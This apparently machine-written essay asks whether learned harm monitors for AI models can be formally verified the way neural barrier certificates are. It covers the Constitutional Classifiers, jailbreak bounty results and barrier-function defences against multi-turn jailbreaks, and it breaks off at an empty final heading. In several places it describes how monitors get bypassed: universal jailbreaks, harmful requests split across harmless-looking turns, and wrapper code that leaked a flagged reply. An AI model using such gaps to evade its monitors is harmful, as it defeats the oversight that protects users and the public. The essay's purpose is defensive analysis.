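# Can learned harm monitors be verified the way neural barrier certificates are?

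## Barrier certificates and harm monitors

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that proves a moving system will never reach a dangerous state. Engineers use such functions for cruise control, robot arms and satellites. More recently, they have trained neural networks to serve as the function and used computers to prove that the trained networks have the required properties. A network that passes is a neural barrier certificate. A learned harm monitor, which has a similar-sounding job, is a model that scores an AI system's text or proposed actions for harm, so that other software can stop the harmful ones. AI companies run these monitors alongside their most capable language models, and the evidence that the monitors work comes mostly from tests.

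A monitor that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave access only to routine defensive security work that weaker models could also do, so the damage was small. But the gap was there at launch, and Anthropic trained a new monitor to close it only after outside researchers had found it.

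Neural barrier certificates suggest a higher standard. If developers could try to prove that a monitor lets no harmful action through, and repair it whenever they found a counterexample (an input on which a required condition fails), they could fix gaps without waiting for an outsider to find them. Whether the method carries over from vehicles to conversations and software tools depends first on what a barrier certificate proves.

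### The barrier conditions

The method starts from a description of the system. A state x is a list of numbers that holds everything relevant to what can happen next. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a car on a race track with five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. A transition model describes which states can follow from a given state x and action u. In the simplest case, it is a function f that gives the next state, x′ = f(x, u). The unsafe set contains the states the system must never reach, such as every state in which the car is off the track.

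Checking safety directly would mean following every possible path of the system forever. Control theorists avoid this by looking for a forward invariant set of states, which is a set that the system never leaves if it starts inside. The standard reference, *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), defines safety in these terms. For a system that moves in discrete steps, proving forward invariance only requires checking that every state in the set leads, in one step, to a state that is also in the set.

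A barrier function B describes such a set by giving each state a number, with zero or more meaning inside. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, state the conditions for systems that move continuously. For systems that move in steps they become:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x in which the system can start.
2. B(x) < 0 for every state x in the unsafe set.
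3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x.

Safety follows by induction. B is nonnegative at the start and every step keeps it nonnegative, so it stays that way forever. Since B is negative in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. As Wang and colleagues point out, this replaces a condition on whole paths with a condition on individual states, so no simulation is needed.

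A barrier certificate's conditions must hold at every state they cover, and a car's states form a continuum, so checking a finite sample cannot prove them. Ren and colleagues note that a neural network trained to satisfy the conditions is an approximation and may fail to give an invariant set. The network is therefore only a candidate until a verifier has passed it. A verifier is a procedure that proves a condition for a whole region of inputs, finds an input that breaks it, or fails to decide. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this check as the main computational bottleneck, which limits both the size of the network and the number of state variables.

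Many systems also have a driver, human or automatic, who chooses among actions. Some of those actions will always be bad, so requiring every possible step to be safe would rule out nearly every such system. The control version of the third condition requires only that, from every state with B at or above zero, at least one available action keeps B at or above zero. A function that meets this condition is called a control barrier function. It guarantees that a safe action exists in each of those states and identifies which actions are safe, but the driver can still choose an unsafe one.

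### A cart and a wall

A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is a pair of whole numbers, the gap d to the wall and the speed v, which is never negative. In each step the driver can brake, coast or accelerate. Braking lowers v by 1 unless the cart is already stopped, coasting leaves v unchanged, and accelerating raises v by 1. The cart then moves forward by its new speed. A state is unsafe if d is below zero, meaning the cart has gone into the wall.

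Suppose a classifier perfectly detects whether the cart has crashed. At d = 3 and v = 5, it correctly outputs "safe", since three units of clear floor remain. The driver then brakes, which is the most cautious action available. The speed falls to 4, the cart moves 4 units, and the gap becomes −1, so the cart still crashes.

As a candidate barrier certificate, this classifier amounts to B = d. B is nonnegative in every state where the cart has not crashed and negative in every state where it has. It fails only the invariance condition, with d = 3, v = 5 as a counterexample. More training data about which carts have crashed would not help, because the classifier already makes no mistakes about that.

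A function that works has to take account of stopping distance. A cart at speed v that brakes at every step travels (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 before it stops. So take

B = d − v(v−1)/2,

which is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. Braking changes d to d − (v−1) and v to v − 1, and the new value is

d − (v−1) − (v−1)(v−2)/2 = d − v(v−1)/2,

the same as before. Braking therefore never lowers B, and a cart with B at or above zero always has a safe action. The crashed states all have B below zero, because the formula subtracts something that is never negative from a d that is already negative. At d = 3 and v = 5, B is 3 − 10 = −7. The cart was lost before it touched the wall, and no choice of function could rescue it: if the cart can start in that state, no valid barrier function exists.

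Of the other two actions, coasting lowers B by v and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1. A supervisor for a careless driver can therefore compute B for the state that the proposed action would produce, allow the action if the result is at least zero, and brake otherwise. The table shows this rule applied to a driver who starts at d = 12 and v = 4, where B = 6, and proposes to coast at every step.

| Step | B if the cart coasts | Action taken | d after | v after | B after |
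|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | coast | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | brake | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | brake | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | coast | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | brake | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cart stops just touching the wall. If that is too close, a stricter condition can be used. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses B(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)B(x), with γ above 0 and at most 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain rule. Setting it to one half means B can lose at most half its value in a step, which rules out the coast in step 1, where B falls from 6 to 2. The race car of Wang and colleagues behaves like the cart, but in more dimensions. As its speed rises, the region of safe positions shrinks inward from the edge of the track.

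### What harm monitors do

Harm monitors differ in the same way as the two functions for the cart. A classifier scores whether the current text, state or action is harmful, while a critic predicts whether harm will follow later if the system takes a given action now. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools, proposes to download a script. A classifier may correctly score the download as harmless, but a critic has to predict what will happen once the agent runs the script. The critic's closest counterpart in control theory is the state-action safety value function, which scores an action by how close the system will come to failure afterwards, given the best control from then on.

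The gate is the rule that allows, blocks or replaces an action according to the monitor's score. Wang and colleagues describe the same arrangement for vehicles and call it a safety filter. It has a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, and an intervention scheme that substitutes the fallback when an action fails the check. In the cart example, the fallback is the brake. The safety guarantee depends on the fallback, since rejecting an action is only useful if a safe one can replace it.

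Most gates for language models let text through when its harm score s is at most a threshold τ. Defining B = τ − s puts the monitor in the same form as a barrier function, where zero or more means safe, but this only changes the notation and proves nothing about safety. Training pushes B below zero on harmful examples and above zero on harmless ones. This loosely resembles a barrier certificate's conditions on unsafe and starting states, but it covers only the examples and omits the condition on how the state changes.

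Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but causes more false alarms, in which the gate stops something harmless, and raising it does the reverse. At launch, Anthropic set Fable 5's biology classifier so broadly that the gate blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these handoffs by about 85% in testing. The classifier that Anthropic retrained in response to the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests on purpose and calls this band a "safety margin". The margin resembles the cart's stopping distance, but the company has no formula for it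 and sets it by judgment.

A harm monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate are each nearly meaningless without the other, since a monitor that blocks everything misses nothing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both. In its method, Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. On Fable 5, the assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. Because the comparison is with another model, the figures don't include harms that both miss. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million harmless conversations would produce ten thousand false flags, which is tolerable for sorting cases for human review but probably not for a gate that interrupts users.

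### The Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented monitors in this family are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of rules on what content is permitted and what is restricted. They had a language model generate training examples from the rules, and trained one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. At each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier uses the text so far to score how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the gate cuts the reply off when the score passes a threshold. This makes the classifier partly a critic, but it is trained to predict only the label of the finished text, not what a reader later does with it.

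The first evidence came from red teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its faults. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting detailed harmful answers to nearly all questions in a domain. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months. None of them got answers to all ten test questions. That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The share of attacks that obtained harmful output fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

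Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, and it held for five days. By the end, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on it, four had passed all eight levels, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. The comparison with the bug bounty is inexact because the questions were different and an automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. Still, the effort was of the same order of magnitude and the result was the opposite, which suggests that several thousand hours without a success is limited evidence that a system is robust.

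*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the guarded model's hidden state (the activations it computes while reading or writing text). The probe scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, also a language model, reads the prompt and reply together, and the gate acts on a weighted average of the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. A false alarm from the probe only adds some computing time, so its threshold can be low. Anthropic puts the total extra computation at about 1%.

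For a month from December 1, 2025, the team ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, so false alarms made up at most that share. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. The evidence on that again comes from red teaming. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found no universal jailbreak and one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that worked on more than five of the eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues report this as the lowest discovery rate of any system they tested, but the count alone is weak support for an improvement. Attackers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield between three and four on average, and chance would produce one or none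 about one time in nine, even if the attempts were independent.

Results also depend on who does the testing. The bounty programme for an intermediate version of the system also produced no universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found several, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and Anthropic writes in its June 2026 post on Fable 5 that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. Neither claim is a mathematical result, but both seem reasonable given the record so far.

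### Tests, probabilities and proofs

The case for the Constitutional Classifiers rests entirely on tests of inputs that people or programs tried. Test results are informative, and for most software they are the only evidence available. But applying them to other inputs requires an assumption about how those inputs relate to the tested ones.

A bound on a probability supplies that assumption: if inputs come from a certain distribution, the monitor fails on at most a certain share of them, with a stated confidence. For example, if the 10,000 prompts behind the 4.4% figure were independent draws from the program that wrote them, the true success rate for prompts from that program is within about 0.4 percentage points of 4.4%, with 95% confidence. Attackers search for inputs that work, rather than drawing prompts from that program, and can reuse any they find. Neither the 4.4% rate nor the one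 vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next attacker will succeed.

A barrier certificate guarantees safety for every input in a stated region, including those an attacker would look for, so the guarantee does not depend on how inputs are distributed. Control theory also has weaker, probabilistic certificates. Wang and colleagues distinguish robust certificates, under which safety holds for every disturbance within set limits, from stochastic ones, under which it holds with a certain probability.

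A proof depends on its description of the system. The proof for the cart assumes that braking lowers the speed by 1. On a wet floor, braking sometimes does nothing, so the cart can crash even though the algebra is correct. A proof about a monitor also doesn't cover the software around it. During the bug bounty of Sharma and colleagues, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software. The output classifier had correctly flagged the reply, and the software still sent up to 128 more tokens of it.

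## How neural barrier certificates are trained and verified

The cart's barrier function came from a formula for stopping distance. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers train a neural network on sampled states and then try to prove that it meets the barrier conditions. When the proof fails, they add the state that violates the conditions to the training data and train again. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate automated this loop for small networks on a laptop in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020). Later work has kept the loop's two parts, a learner that trains the candidate network and a verifier that checks it.

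### The learner and the verifier

The systems in that paper move continuously, so the condition on how the state changes is about rates instead of steps. If f(x) is the velocity of the state at x, then B changes at the rate

Ḃ(x) = ∂B/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ(x).

The conditions on starting and unsafe states stay the same. The third condition becomes Ḃ ≥ 0 wherever B = 0, so B is not falling when the system is at the edge of the safe set.

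1. The learner draws 500 or 1,000 random states from the starting set, the unsafe set and the region as a whole.
2. It trains a small network on them, using a loss with one term for each condition.
3. The verifier writes the network out as a formula and asks a solver for a state that breaks a condition, meaning one that satisfies

(x is a starting state and B(x) < 0) or (x is unsafe and B(x) ≥ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) < 0).

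4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a barrier certificate and the loop ends.
5. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. The learner scatters new points around it, moves them in the direction that makes the violation worse, adds them all to the samples and goes back to step 2.

Almost no random sample lies exactly on the edge, so the third loss term covers every sample with B below a small positive value. Training can eliminate a plain penalty on falling B by shifting B until no samples are left in that band. Peruffo and colleagues saw this happen whatever the width of the band, so they replaced the penalty with a reward for samples in the band where B is rising.

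The edge condition is also too weak. Suppose a point moves right along a line at speed 1, starts at or to the left of −0.5, and must never reach 0.5. The function B = −x³ is positive on the starting states and negative on the unsafe ones. It is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change, −3x², is also zero. All three conditions hold, yet the point moves into the unsafe set. Requiring Ḃ > 0 on the edge fixes this. Training is unlikely to produce this exact function, but a solver would accept it.

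The loop certified all eight test systems, which had between two and eight variables, and kept doing so over 100 repeat runs. Peruffo and colleagues say the loop needed little data because it used counterexamples. On an obstacle-avoidance problem it used 500 samples, where an earlier method without counterexamples used about two million. However, the first candidate for that problem passed, so no counterexample entered the training data. Five of the other systems took two rounds, and only one took as many as eight. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the loop works when a candidate needs many repairs.

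### Checking every state

The check in step 3 is the hard part, and there are three main ways to do it.

**Satisfiability solvers** take a logical formula over real numbers and either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. Z3, a widely used solver, is exact in both cases but handles only polynomials, so Peruffo and colleagues mostly gave their networks polynomial activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers). Another solver, dReal, also handles exponentials and trigonometric functions, but works within a small numerical tolerance. Its proofs that no counterexample exists are sound, but a counterexample it reports may only come close to breaking the condition, and so does not strictly disprove the candidate. In the train-and-verify loop, such a false alarm does little harm because it only adds a training point.

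**Enumerating linear regions.** Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs max(0, y) for an input y. Such a network is piecewise linear. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of the state space, and inside that region B(x) = w · x + b for some fixed w and b. Ren and colleagues prove that the set where B ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if, in every region that the edge passes through,

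w · f(x) ≥ 0 for every x on that piece of the edge.

The vector w points in the direction in which B rises fastest, so the inequality means that the system never moves outward across the boundary of the safe set. Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a single failing region disproves the candidate rather than leaving the question open. The theorem assumes that B is positive throughout the interior of the safe set and zero only on its boundary.

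To find the regions, the algorithm takes one state with B above zero and one with B below zero, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the edge. It then moves from region to region across shared faces until it finds no new ones. If the edge is connected, this reaches every region the edge passes through. In each region an optimiser searches for the lowest value of w · f(x), and any state where this value is negative is a counterexample. When the dynamics are nonlinear, the optimiser may miss the minimum, so dReal has to check the regions where the optimiser found no counterexample.

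Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on four systems and found that 17 were barrier certificates and seven were not. For comparison, they ran an exact method that Hongchao Zhang, Junlin Wu and two colleagues had published in 2023. It verified five of the 24 networks and crashed on six. The older method examines every combination of regions that meet at the edge, and n regions that share a point give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

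*SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) also enumerates regions, but it changes the training as well. Its loss penalises differences between the activation patterns of samples near the edge, so that the edge passes through fewer regions. For a spacecraft-docking problem with six variables, the strongest penalty cut the number of regions from 6,371 to 627, and the certified set covered as much of the safe region as before. SEEV also handles systems with a controller, where each state on the edge needs at least one action that keeps the system inside. It tries quick sufficient tests first and runs the exact check only where they fail. Ren and colleagues describe their method as the first that can disprove a ReLU barrier certificate. That seems too strong, since SEEV's exact check already returned counterexamples and fed them back into training.

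**Bound propagation.** The third approach computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output over a whole region of states. A network with one neuron and one input is enough to show how:

B(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1.

On this interval, ReLU(x) lies between the lines 0 and (x + 1)/2. Substituting the lower line gives B ≥ 0.1 − x/2, which is −0.4 at worst, and the upper line gives B ≤ 0.6, so the sign of B is still unknown. Splitting the interval at zero removes the approximation, because ReLU(x) is exactly 0 on the left half and exactly x on the right. B is then at least 0.1 on both halves.

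Vertovec and colleagues extend this idea from the value of B to its rate of change, which is harder because the gradient of a network is a product of one factor per layer. They bound each product with a standard trick. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and so

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀,

which is linear in a and b. They bound the dynamics too, using a linear approximation with a guaranteed limit on its error. Together these give linear limits on the whole barrier condition over a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. A linear function takes its lowest value on such a shape at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the lower limit satisfies the condition at every corner, the region is proved. If the upper limit violates the condition, the candidate is disproved. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the region across its longest edge and tries both pieces.

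The splitting is adaptive, so regions can stay large where B is far from zero and the condition holds by a wide margin. Most of the computation goes to regions where B or that margin is close to zero. If a candidate meets a condition with no margin, the bounds may never become tight enough to prove it, however small the regions.

### How the cost grows

The table gives results from these experiments. It lists the number of neurons in each hidden layer, so 64-64 means two layers of 64. The times come from different computers and different systems, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

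| Method and source | State variables | Hidden layers | Checking time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, Peruffo and colleagues | 2 | 10-10-10 | 0.04 s | proved |
| Solver, Peruffo and colleagues | 8 | 2 (linear) | 75 s | proved |
| dReal, run by Vertovec and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 64-64 | 635 s; 1,820 s; timeout | two proved, one undecided |
| dReal and Z3, run by Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 16-16 | over 3 hours | undecided |
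| Regions, Ren and colleagues | 2 | 96-96 | 774 s | disproved |
| Regions, Ren and colleagues | 3 | 96-96 | 19,686 s | proved |
| Regions, Ren and colleagues | 4 | 48 | 9,993 s | proved |
| Regions, Ren and colleagues | 6 | 12-12 | 31,113 s | disproved |
| Regions (SEEV), Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 512-512 | 3.3 s | proved |
| Regions (SEEV), Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 8-8-8-8 | 60 s | proved |
| Regions (SEEV), Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 16-16-16-16 | 22 s | proved |
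| Bounds, Vertovec and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 64-64 | 1.7 s; 5.8 s; 25 s | all proved |
| Bounds, Vertovec and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 128-256-128 | 145 s | proved |
| Bounds, Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | 64-64 | 2,147 s | proved |

The eight-variable result of Peruffo and colleagues is weaker than the number of variables suggests, because its network has only two neurons with first-order activations and can only represent a linear function. The certificate is therefore a flat surface between the starting and unsafe states. Even much smaller problems are hard for solvers when the network is nonlinear, as the two dReal rows show.

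How long region enumeration takes depends mainly on how many linear regions the edge crosses. SEEV's network for a two-variable system has 1,024 neurons, but its edge crosses only 15 regions, and the check took 3.3 seconds. The four-layer network for the spacecraft has 32 neurons and 4,918 regions, and checking it took a minute. Extra variables make the check slower because they let the neurons divide the space into more regions. Sixteen lines divide a plane into at most 137 pieces, while sixteen hyperplanes can divide six-dimensional space into 14,893, and each further layer subdivides those pieces.

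Adding neurons has a similar effect when there are many variables. With a light penalty, the spacecraft network had 2,753 boundary regions with two layers of eight neurons and about 204,000 with two layers of sixteen. Without the penalty, Zhang and colleagues could not train a verifiable network of the larger size. On the four-variable system of Ren and colleagues, going from 16 to 48 neurons in a single layer raised the checking time from under 10 seconds to nearly three hours.

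Bound propagation handles large networks better, because a bigger network mostly makes each region slower to check. The 128-256-128 network of Vertovec and colleagues took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with about one millisecond for their 64-64 networks. But extra variables multiply the number of regions. Halving the width of every region along each variable produces 4 times as many regions with two variables, 16 times as many with four and 256 times as many with eight. The 64-64 networks needed between 1,400 and 25,000 regions for systems with two or three variables, and three million for a cart balancing a pole, which has four.

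This growth with the number of variables is the more serious obstacle. With a faster computer or a better bound, verification can handle a wider network, but only a few more variables.

### When the loop does not end

Each check gives a reliable answer if it finishes, but the basic loop doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever produce a candidate that passes. Sometimes no valid barrier function exists, as with a cart that can start at d = 3 and v = 5. Even when one exists, retraining changes every weight in the network, so fixing the candidate at one state can make it fail at others. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) points out that a new candidate may be no closer to a valid one than the last.

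The cart shows how a loop can make progress forever without finishing. Suppose the learner can only propose functions of the form

B = d − a · v(v−1),

with one adjustable weight a between 0 and 1. The stopping-distance formula has a = ½. Larger values are valid too, and merely more cautious. Every smaller value fails at some speed, because it underestimates how far the cart travels while braking.

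The learner starts at a = 0, where B is the gap to the wall. The verifier returns d = 3, v = 5, the cart that crashes even if it brakes. Excluding this state requires B(3, 5) = 3 − 20a to be negative, so a must exceed 0.15. A learner that makes the smallest repair moves to 0.16. The verifier then returns d = 4, v = 5, the learner moves to 0.21, and so on. Each counterexample is a cart that is already bound to crash, so its gap d is less than v(v−1)/2, and excluding it never requires a to reach ½. If the repairs are small enough, the loop runs forever and a stays below ½.

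A better learner would use the first counterexample to discard every value up to 0.15, then propose the midpoint of the remaining range, 0.575, which passes.

Chen and colleagues do the same with many weights. They train the whole network first, then freeze every layer but the last. The candidate becomes

B(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + … + c_Mφ_M(x) + b,

where the φs are the fixed outputs of the earlier layers and only the c's and b can change. For any given state, the conditions on starting and unsafe states are linear inequalities in these weights. The plain invariance condition is not, because it applies only if B(x) ≥ 0, and whether that holds depends on the weights. They therefore use the stronger condition B(x′) ≥ γB(x) for every state in the region, which is linear once γ is fixed. (Their full version uses several functions at once, with a matrix in place of γ.)

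The valid weights now form a convex set, so any mixture of two valid choices is also valid. Each counterexample gives a flat cut that separates the current candidate from all the valid weights. The learner then proposes the analytic centre of the remaining weights, a point well away from all the cuts so far, so the next cut removes a large part of the search space whatever its direction. This is a cutting-plane method, a well-studied technique in convex optimisation.

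If the set of valid weights contains a ball of radius ε, the loop is guaranteed to end with a valid choice after a number of rounds at most proportional to N²/ε², where N is the number of weights in the last layer. For the six-variable drone in the paper's experiments, N is 210.

The guarantee assumes that the frozen layers admit a valid last layer that stays valid when its weights change slightly, and nobody knows in advance whether they do. If they do not, the whole network needs retraining and the original problem returns. The guarantee also bounds the number of rounds rather than the total time, and each round includes a full verification that may be slow.

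Chen and colleagues ran the loop with and without this fine-tuning, eight times per setting with a two-hour limit. On a two-variable system, fine-tuning raised the number of successes from three to five with one verifier and from one to four with another. On the drone, all eight runs succeeded either way with the first verifier, and fine-tuning raised the count from one to six with the second. With only eight runs per setting, the increase from three to five could easily be luck, but the increase from one to six is less likely to be. The two drone runs that still failed with fine-tuning ran out of time, despite a qualified guarantee that they would terminate.

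Their experiments also contain two practical lessons for repairing a model from counterexamples. They always try a quick gradient search first, because it often finds a violation without the computationally intensive verifier. Before each new round of training, they shrink the weights towards zero and add noise, because earlier work had found that continuing from the old weights can make a network generalise worse.

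### Language models as learners

The verifier checks any candidate it receives, so candidates can come from any source. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the barrier function as a formula. The benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight variables, and 68 of them also need a controller, which the model must design at the same time. The prompt gives the dynamics, the starting set and the unsafe set, along with a solved example of a similar system if the library has one. A test on 5,000 sampled states filters out bad proposals with little computation, and a solver such as Z3 then attempts a proof. If that fails, the next prompt includes the violated condition and the counterexample. The model gets up to 25 attempts.

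Many of the resulting certificates are simple enough to check by hand. In one two-variable system, each step moves the state to a point a hundred times closer to the origin. The model's certificate, with its sign converted, is

B = 0.5 − x₁² − x₂².

The barrier certificate B is at least zero on the starting set, where x₁² + x₂² never exceeds 0.4625, and negative on the unsafe set, where the sum is at least 0.5625. Each step reduces the sum, so B can only increase.

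With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 systems and GPT-4o solved 17. The full procedure raised these to 90 and 46. Of Claude's 90 successes, 49 came on the first attempt and 41 after at least one failure. Taheri and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback from the verifier helps. It probably does, but the experiment did not test the models with 25 attempts and no feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

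Both models are old by now, and current ones would probably propose better candidates, but the solvers would still be a bottleneck. On some of the ten unsolved systems, the solvers failed as well as the model, because checks timed out on mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. The procedure also allows Taylor approximations (polynomials that are close to another function near a point) where a solver cannot handle the original function. Vertovec and colleagues bound the error of such approximations. Without a bound, the solver's proof applies to a slightly different system.

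### What the proofs take as given

All of these methods need a description of the dynamics, usually an explicit formula for f. The method of Vertovec and colleagues needs only guaranteed bounds on f over each region, which can come from a limit on how quickly f changes or, if f is itself a neural network, from bound propagation. The controller can be a neural network too. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, trained networks control both systems, and the proofs cover each network together with the physics. But a proof requires some bound on what happens next from every state, and observed behaviour alone does not supply one.

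The unsafe set also has to be defined explicitly. In these papers it is usually a ball, a box or a combination of a few such shapes. For an aircraft that must avoid a tree trunk, it is every position within 0.2 units of the trunk's centre. The definition determines whether a given state is unsafe, so nobody has to make that judgement.

The guarantee may also cover only a small region. Chen and colleagues prove only that the system stays safe while it remains inside the box they checked. Their drone's box is one unit wide in each direction, and the drone must start within a space of 0.02 by 0.1 by 0.05 units, with its velocity known to within 0.0002.

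Finally, the state must be a short list of numbers, and none of the systems here has more than eight. SEEV's 512-512 network is the largest, with about 264,000 weights, far fewer than even a small language model has.

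## The view that a monitor can act as a barrier over conversations and hidden states

Several research groups have applied barrier functions to language models, whose state is harder to describe than a car's position and speed. They define the state as the text written so far, a learned summary of the conversation, or the model's hidden state. They argue that a harm monitor's score can serve as B in any of these spaces, and that a gate or controller built on it will keep the model inside a safe set. In experiments, the methods make attacks less successful, sometimes much less. The theorems published with them provide much weaker support than the experiments, because they assume most of what is hard to prove when constructing a barrier certificate.

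The simplest version works on one token at a time. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The transition model is then exact, since the next state is the current text plus that token. A classifier's score serves as the barrier function B. Before each token, a filter computes B for the text with each likely candidate added, and rules out any candidate that would take B below a fixed share of its current value. The model samples from the rest, with their relative probabilities unchanged. B stays at or above zero as long as the filter can find an acceptable token.

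Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter with an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, using it to steer Llama 3 8B towards positive text. In the runs they plot, B stayed positive throughout. But when another language model rated the texts, average positiveness rose only from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39 at all but the strictest setting. That setting, which never lets B fall, reached 0.66, though one of its texts ended in cheerful hashtags. The filter kept the classifier's score within the required limits but only loosely enforced positive sentiment, probably in part because the classifier was trained on complete texts and the filter applies it to unfinished ones such as "It is a".

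### A barrier over whole conversations

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply the idea to whole turns of a conversation. Their target is the multi-turn jailbreak, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. A monitor that reads one message at a time can miss this, so they need a state that carries the history. They build it from four networks:

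1. An embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers that reflect its meaning, converts the user's query and the model's reply at turn k into vectors uₖ and zₖ.
2. A small network f updates the state with each query, xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), starting from zero.
3. Another small network predicts the embedding of the reply from xₖ and uₖ. Training reduces the error of this prediction, so the state has to retain whatever helps to predict replies.
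4. The safety predictor takes the state before a query, together with the query, and predicts how a judge model will score the reply. Scores run from 1 to 5, and only 5 counts as harmful.

With the sign converted, the predictor's output is a margin:

m(x, u) = (probability of the likeliest safe score) − (probability of a 5).

The predictor evaluates a reply before the model has written it, so it is a critic with a one-turn lookahead. However, its labels come from a judge's reading of the reply, not from later outcomes.

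Let Qₖ be the set of all queries that a user might reasonably send at turn k, given the conversation so far. The barrier function takes the worst case over this set:

Bₖ(x) = [minimum of m(x, u) over all u in Qₖ] − η,

where η is a threshold at or above zero. If B is positive, no reasonable next query will get a harmful reply, according to the predictor. The user is treated as an opponent here, so the condition has to hold for every query. For the cart, one safe action was enough.

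The main theorem gives conditions under which a model is "invariantly safe", meaning that replies which start in a certain safe set stay in it whatever reasonable query comes next. At every turn k, it requires

Bₖ(xₖ₋₁) > 0, and Bₖ₊₁(f(xₖ₋₁, u)) > 0 for every u in Qₖ.

The first part rules out a successful attack on this turn. Under the second part, every query leads to a state from which no query succeeds on the next turn.

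Nobody can list every reasonable query, so Hu and colleagues add a corollary. It assumes that each query in the data is the worst one possible, both for its own turn and for the turn after. The minimum over Qₖ then equals the value at the observed query, and the conditions reduce to

m(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) > η and m(xₖ, uₖ₊₁) > η.

These are easy to compute. The training data are 5,327 conversations in which four attack programs tried to get harmful replies from GPT-3.5, succeeding in 2,254. Training uses the usual loss for predicting the judge's score, plus two losses based on the corollary.

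The safe-set loss is meant to keep the margin on the correct side of the threshold. As printed, though, its sign depends on the label the network predicts, so at the training threshold of η = 0 it directly affects only turns the predictor already labels harmful, making the predictor more confident about them. The invariance loss penalises a negative margin on the following turn, but it skips the last three turns of each conversation, where a successful attack is likely to leave the safe set.

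In use, the gate computes m for the query that arrives and blocks the query if m is at or below η. It doesn't search for the worst query.

### What the dialogue theorem assumes

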